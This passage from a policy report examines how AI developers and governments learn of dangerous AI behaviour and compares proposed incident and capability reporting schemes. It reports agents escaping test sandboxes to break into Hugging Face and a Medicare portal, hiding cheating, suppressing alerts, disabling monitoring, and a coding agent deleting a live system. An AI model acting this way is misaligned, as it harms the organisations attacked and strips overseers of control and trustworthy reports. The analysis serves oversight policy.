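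None of the incident deadlines clearly covered these two cases. The table shows when a report would have been due if the deadlines had applied, counting from three dates on which OpenAI knew something about the cases.

| What OpenAI knew | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | California, 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July: agents had taken over an internal service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July | The Hugging Face intrusion began on 11 July |
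| 20 July: its agents were probably involved at Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August | Public statement on 21 July |
| 12 August: an agent had broken into the Medicare portal | 15 August | 17 August | 27 August | E-mail to Services Australia on 10 September |

Counted from 5 July, the New York and EU deadlines would have expired before the intrusion began. A prompt report might have let officials ask why the tests were continuing, though they would have had to read it and respond within one to three days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took almost twice as long as California's law allows for the incidents it covers.

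KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because the intrusion caused no injury or catastrophe and happened during a type of evaluation that the law excludes. But the exclusion applies only to tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. dpa-AFX reports that a UN-backed scientific panel found that some of the agents had concealed their attempts to cheat. California could perhaps have argued that this concealment was reportable deception, but it would also have had to show that the concealment increased the risk of catastrophe.

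New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's duties may not cover models in testing, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the intrusion, was also a commercial product, so the Commission may have a better argument about it than about the internal research model that did most of the damage. Australia was still considering whether to require reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents.

### Other incidents during tests

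Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the first break-in happened in April, the public learned of it at least three months later, a delay close to that in the Medicare case. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a testing partner had misconfigured the environment, giving the models real internet access instead of a simulation.

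When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion in July, it and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping from their test environments. Meta and Google disclosed test incidents later, so the lack of earlier announcements was poor evidence that other companies had nothing to report.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. A reporting deadline measured in days would make no difference to such an incident while it was happening.

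### Inquiries since the summer

American officials began asking OpenAI for information soon after the Hugging Face intrusion. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers in August, and Senator Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

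California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK.

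No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. Even if the state's numbers are right, losing control of an agent does not mean an attack succeeded, and some of the 80 cases may have been minor.

The European inquiry is at an earlier stage. KultureGeek reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered two sets of questions from the Commission by 24 November, more than four months after the intrusion at Hugging Face. By early December the Commission had announced no findings against either company.

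### What so few cases can show

A handful of cases can show that a kind of delay is possible but not how common it is, so averaging the dates in the first table would not give a reliable reporting time for the industry. Most of the cases came from OpenAI, which may have had more incidents, searched harder for them, or faced more pressure to publish. If the complaint's two figures count the same kind of event, only about a third of OpenAI's own incidents were public by mid-November.

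The record also over-represents incidents that came to light quickly. If an agent broke into a system in November 2026 and disclosure took as long as in the Medicare case, the public would hear of it in February 2027. Some incidents may never be found. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

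The record is even less complete for capabilities. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was the victim, but when a company keeps a new ability to itself, there is no victim to notice. OpenAI's statement about Astra shows that a developer can disclose a worrying result within a day of reaching a conclusion, but not how many other results developers kept private or how long they took to reach their conclusions.

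Looking for old incidents is also expensive. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review of about 50 petabytes of data was costing more than $500,000 a day. The review goes back only to November 2025. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, and would then have few old incidents to report even if its agents had caused many.

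## What reporting systems have been proposed?

In 2026 officials sometimes learned of dangerous AI behaviour from a company's blog post, or from an e-mail that arrived almost three months late. Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to inform them sooner. Some apply when a developer discovers a dangerous ability, and others only after an accident or a near miss.

| Proposal | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Speed | What follows |
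|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure (2024) | Developers, outside evaluators, researchers, government testers | Evidence of a dangerous ability | A coordinator, ideally in the US government | Before the public learns of it | Agencies and companies check the evidence and prepare defences |
| Central AGI project (2025) | The project's technical teams | A set date, a rise in compute or a listed ability | Project leaders, internal auditors, risk monitors | For example every three months, plus an emergency channel | Anything up to a halt |
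| Adverse-event reporting (2025) | Developers and users | Harm or a near miss after release | A government-run or government-backed system | For legislators to decide | Regulators look for patterns and adjust the rules |
| Cross-border escalation (2026) | Whoever assesses an incident | An incident that meets set criteria | Governments that may need to coordinate | At once for three kinds of incident | Escalation, an alert or no international action |
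| Open-source monitoring (2026) | Independent analysts | Public signs that a system is outside human control | Policymakers, researchers, the public | Not in real time | Warnings, and a case for access to private data |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Governments | A serious incident or a crossed capability threshold | Other states, perhaps through a new institution | Not specified | States meet |
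| Paris Call (November 2026) | Developers and governments | Early warning signs and serious incidents | One another | Not specified | Perhaps a new mechanism for cooperation |

### Giving defenders a head start

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) applies a method from computer security to AI. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. The paper proposes treating "dual-use" AI abilities, which can serve attack or defence, in the same way. Under its definition, taken from President Biden's executive order, these include abilities that make it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or let a model escape human control through deception.

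Whoever finds such an ability would tell the developer and a central coordinator, which would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", who include government agencies, other AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order. In one scenario, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own. The coordinator alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which verifies the result. The government and the developer can then use the model to find flaws in the infrastructure and repair them before an attacker has anything similar.

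The government could also order tests of other models of similar size or with similar post-training. This would be valuable for updated systems, because if a new training method or harness has given one company's model a dangerous ability, other companies' models may have acquired it too without anyone checking.

Defenders keep their head start only while attackers don't know about the ability or don't have a model with it. A notice is therefore much less useful if people have already downloaded the model's weights. Even when a model is well guarded, defenders have limited time, because training an equally capable one gets cheaper every year.

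The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Many complained, unprompted, that existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. A cautious company might respond by reporting everything, while another might report nothing because it couldn't tell whether the law would protect its report. Interviews are good for finding such obstacles, but they can't establish how well the system would work.

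### A reporting line below the danger line

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what should happen if the US government takes over AGI development and runs it as a single project, without taking a position on whether it should. Under her proposal, technical staff would report to the project's leaders, not to an outside regulator, but a regulator could use the same triggers for reporting.

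Her most useful idea is to set the level of ability that staff must report well below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so that leaders hear about a system while they still have time to decide what to do. Until researchers have better tests, she would set the reporting level very low.

Staff would report on a regular schedule, whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list, and whenever "effective compute" rose by a set amount. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements such as better algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse cites company frameworks that called for new evaluations each time effective compute doubled (OpenAI), quadrupled (Anthropic) or grew sixfold (Google DeepMind). Over a 64-fold rise, these rules would have produced six evaluations at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

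Quarterly reports are too slow for a sudden discovery. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Australian officials took almost 36 hours to find OpenAI's e-mail about the Medicare portal.

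She also wants a channel for staff who disagree with their managers about safety. Someone would have to resolve each complaint, not just record it, and employees could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

### How many alarms would be false?

A low reporting threshold will produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 19 of the 190 harmless ones. The test classifies 90% of each group correctly, but only 9 of its 28 alarms (32%) are correct because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. If only 2 of the 200 were dangerous, about 8% of the alarms would be correct. Alarms are least reliable when dangerous models are still rare, which is when a warning would be most valuable.

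A regulator should act on an alarm if the probability that the alarm is right, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. If a second test costs a hundredth of the harm it could help prevent, the regulator should order it when the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being right. If a halt costs half as much as the harm it would prevent, that chance must be above 50%. With 32% of alarms correct, a regulator facing these costs should order second tests but not halts.

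If the second test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 correct alarms and about 2 of the 19 false ones. About 81% of the models that both tests flag will have crossed the line, which is enough to justify a halt. However, requiring both tests to agree will miss about two dangerous models instead of one. The second test must also differ enough from the first that the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

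The regulator can also change the score at which the test raises an alarm. The table uses invented figures for the same 200 models.

| Reporting line | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Alarms that are right | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 10 | 57 of 190 | 15% | 0 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 32% | 1 |
| High | 6 of 10 | 2 of 190 | 75% | 4 |

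If every alarm led to a second test costing $50,000, the low line would cost about $3.4 million and miss no dangerous models. If every alarm instead led to a halt costing the developer $20 million, developers of harmless models would lose $1.14 billion under the low line and $40 million under the high line. A more expensive response therefore calls for a higher line. A regulator can use both lines, requiring a second test above the low one and a halt above the high one, so that the four dangerous models between them still get a second test.

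### Learning from accidents

Some dangers appear only once a system is in use. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI modelled on those in health care and transport. Drug companies, doctors and others have long reported injuries and near misses to public bodies, which look for patterns that no single hospital or company could see.

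Legislators would have to decide which events to cover, what information to collect, who must report and how soon, who may see the reports, and what penalties and protections to include. Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reports only of severe, narrowly defined events and let people report less serious ones voluntarily. They worry that a broad or ambiguous duty would discourage people from taking part or fill the system with poor reports.

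Some agencies could act on the reports without new powers. American regulators of medicines and road vehicles can already order recalls of unsafe products, including ones that use AI, but they need to know which products have problems.

Like the incident laws already in force, this kind of system would miss a dangerous ability that nobody had yet used. Reporting near misses would help more if the duty also covered internal testing. OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own services six days before they began breaking into Hugging Face, and a regulator would have wanted a report of that takeover.

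Once an authority has a report, it must decide whether to tell other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers eight criteria for this decision, including whether AI caused the incident, how severe the harm is and whether it can spread across borders. The authority can then escalate the incident for international coordination, send an alert, or take no international action.

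Three kinds of incident would require immediate escalation, even if nobody had yet been hurt: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the model itself. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Developers may see the dangerous event but not the harm that follows elsewhere, so a rule that requires confirmed harm can leave them with nothing to report.

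Gomez and colleagues would also group incidents that share a cause. They cite Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images of people per hour. An official who judged each image separately might not consider any serious enough to escalate.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Because they wrote the criteria and also chose the incidents, the exercise is more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often the criteria would be right.

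One weakness is that some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the presence of such harm triggered escalation, escalation would be constant. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which monitor fraud losses continuously and act when they exceed an agreed level. The same approach would suit an AI system that improves through many small updates.

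### Watching from outside

All of these schemes need someone with inside knowledge, or a victim, to come forward. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, investigate what outsiders could discover from public information. They propose an international network of monitors, independent of the AI companies, to look for systems operating outside human control.

The monitors would collect conversations users post online in which a system deceives someone or pursues a goal nobody gave it. A British project called the Loss of Control Observatory has already documented hundreds of incidents this way. The monitors would also check public internet records for signs that a system was making unexpected connections or copying itself. They would compare what systems told their operators with what the systems did.

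The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought two patterns in a system's output were especially informative. One is doing far more than a task requires. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was asked to fix a routine bug but deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The other is using highly sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose, such as an intelligence agency's techniques to book a restaurant table. A regulator could treat that as a hint that a system was more capable than its developer had disclosed.

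The paper is less convincing about how much outsiders can see. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look is traffic to the companies that run advanced models, but those companies and cloud providers hold most of the useful records. They rate unexpected connections as hard to detect without a regulator's powers. Their methods are based on 14 interviews and have not yet been tested on a confirmed case of the kind the researchers most fear. They accept that a loss of control can't be detected from public information in real time or with high confidence.

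Independent monitors would be a useful check on companies' reports because they don't need developers' cooperation. Bollinger and colleagues think charitable donations could fund the monitors at first, and regard steady funding from outside the industry as the most important step. But the monitors would learn almost nothing about models that companies use only internally.

### Telling other countries

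In 2025 an expert panel chaired by the futurist Jerome Glenn prepared a report on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of its former presidents. The report recommended a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give countries early warning. It also recommended an international certification system, a UN convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI.

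President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its signatories ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

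Press reports, including one from dpa-AFX, said that 22 countries signed. The published list has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

Some reports were also unclear about who made the proposal. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) says António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged countries to explore the institution. But in his post, reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), he welcomed the two leaders' initiative and summarised what it called for. His own remarks five days earlier were more general. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted countries to agree on how to identify when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards, and warned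 that isolated pauses nobody could verify would not solve the problem.

The Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign it. The new institution might therefore have no way of knowing that an American company's model had crossed a threshold. A government might also prefer to keep a valuable ability secret from its rivals.

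Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a similar body within the UN, but wanted to leave its form open so that nobody would reject it merely for being part of the UN. The comparison has limits because nuclear inspectors can measure and seal a stock of uranium, whereas a developer can make an AI system more capable the day after an inspection without moving any material.

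Governments could begin with existing UN arrangements. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) describes an independent scientific panel and an annual global dialogue, both of which the General Assembly established in 2025. The annual dialogue is too slow to deal with a newly discovered AI ability. The panel can work faster, but its brief on the Hugging Face intrusion appeared ten weeks after the event.

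The campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks seeking a global agreement is too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told a news agency that negotiations would take years, while the EU and the US could already enforce existing laws and make developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Enforcement could begin sooner, but existing laws mostly require reports of incidents, so even if they were strictly enforced, other countries would often not learn about a new ability before it caused harm.

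On 9 November another group signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories were six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

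The French presidency's statement included no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Britain took part in the meeting and wants to pursue AI safety when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 might be a better place for an agreement on notification, since it includes both the United States and China.

### Objections to reporting

Spies and criminals would want a collection of notices about dangerous abilities, because it would list which models were worth stealing and what they could do. The coordinated disclosure scheme addresses this risk by sending each report only to the people who need it. A first notice could also leave out the prompts and methods that produced the result, and testers could examine those on the developer's premises.

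Secrecy can let officials hide their failure to act. The Paris signatories plan to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common public repository. A regulator could also publish the date and general subject of each notice after a fixed delay, so outsiders could at least check how long officials took to respond.

Companies may object that reports will help their competitors. Just learning that a rival's model can do something shows them that the research is worth pursuing. The coordinator could ask every developer of similar models to run the same test, without naming the company that prompted the request, though with so few leading developers, the others might guess which one it was. But a company that can keep its methods secret loses much less than one that has to publish them. A duty that applies to all leading developers also puts none of them at a special disadvantage.

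Small firms have a stronger complaint about cost, because a $50,000 test is trivial for a company worth billions but takes 5% of the budget of a start-up with $1 million to spend. Gailmard and colleagues' narrow duty would help, as would starting with the most advanced models, as the disclosure proposal recommends. Exempting all small firms would go too far, because a small team can build a specialised tool for designing pathogens. The government could instead ask small firms for a brief notice and itself pay for any second test.

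The agencies may be unable to handle the reports they receive. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, when Amazon alone was investing $4 billion in Anthropic. If a second test takes one team two weeks, the 28 alarms in the earlier example would occupy just over one team for a year, and the 67 alarms from the low line would occupy between two and three. That many teams would be affordable, but someone would have to hire them before the reports arrive. The disclosure proposal also warns of over-reporting, citing the difficulties of CyberTipline, the American hotline for reports of online child sexual abuse.

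### Making companies look, and tell

The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to report gives companies a reason not to test their models. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a reporting threshold. A test would cost $1 million, and a positive result would lead to a delay costing $30 million. Testing has an expected cost of $10 million, while not testing costs nothing unless something goes wrong later. Many developers would test anyway, for safety or their reputation, but the rule would favour those that didn't.

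Protecting people who report in good faith makes honesty less risky. International aviation rules, which Gomez and colleagues cite, require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to fine a company over a problem it reported promptly, and to respond to a first notice with at most another test. Employees need separate protection, because engineers may want to report a problem when their company doesn't. Hastings-Woodhouse would protect staff who reasonably believe that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely. These protections shouldn't excuse a company from paying for damage it has caused, and they don't address companies that avoid looking for problems.

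Under a duty to test, a company could not use ignorance as a defence. The duty would need a minimum standard of effort, or a developer could run a weak test and truthfully report that it found nothing. A company that ran a proper test could still hide the result. If reporting a result would cause a delay costing $30 million, and officials discover one in five hidden results, the fine must exceed $150 million for hiding to cost more on average than reporting. The maximum fines in California and New York are far below that.

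Independent verification makes hiding a result riskier. If outside testers raised the chance of discovery from one in five to four in five, a fine of about $38 million would be enough to deter this. The testers could rerun a random sample of a developer's tests, so the developer wouldn't know which results they would check. But verification is expensive, and it gives more people access to dangerous models. It also fails if the developer can limit what the testers see or stop them from reporting it.

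A duty to test should come first, because random outside checks and protection for prompt reports achieve little if there are no results to verify or protect. The checks would make the duty credible, and the protection would give companies a reason to come forward before a check. The disclosure proposal adds a useful safeguard for cases where developers pay their evaluators. The evaluators would send evidence of a dangerous ability to the coordinator as well as the developer, so the developer couldn't keep a bad result private.
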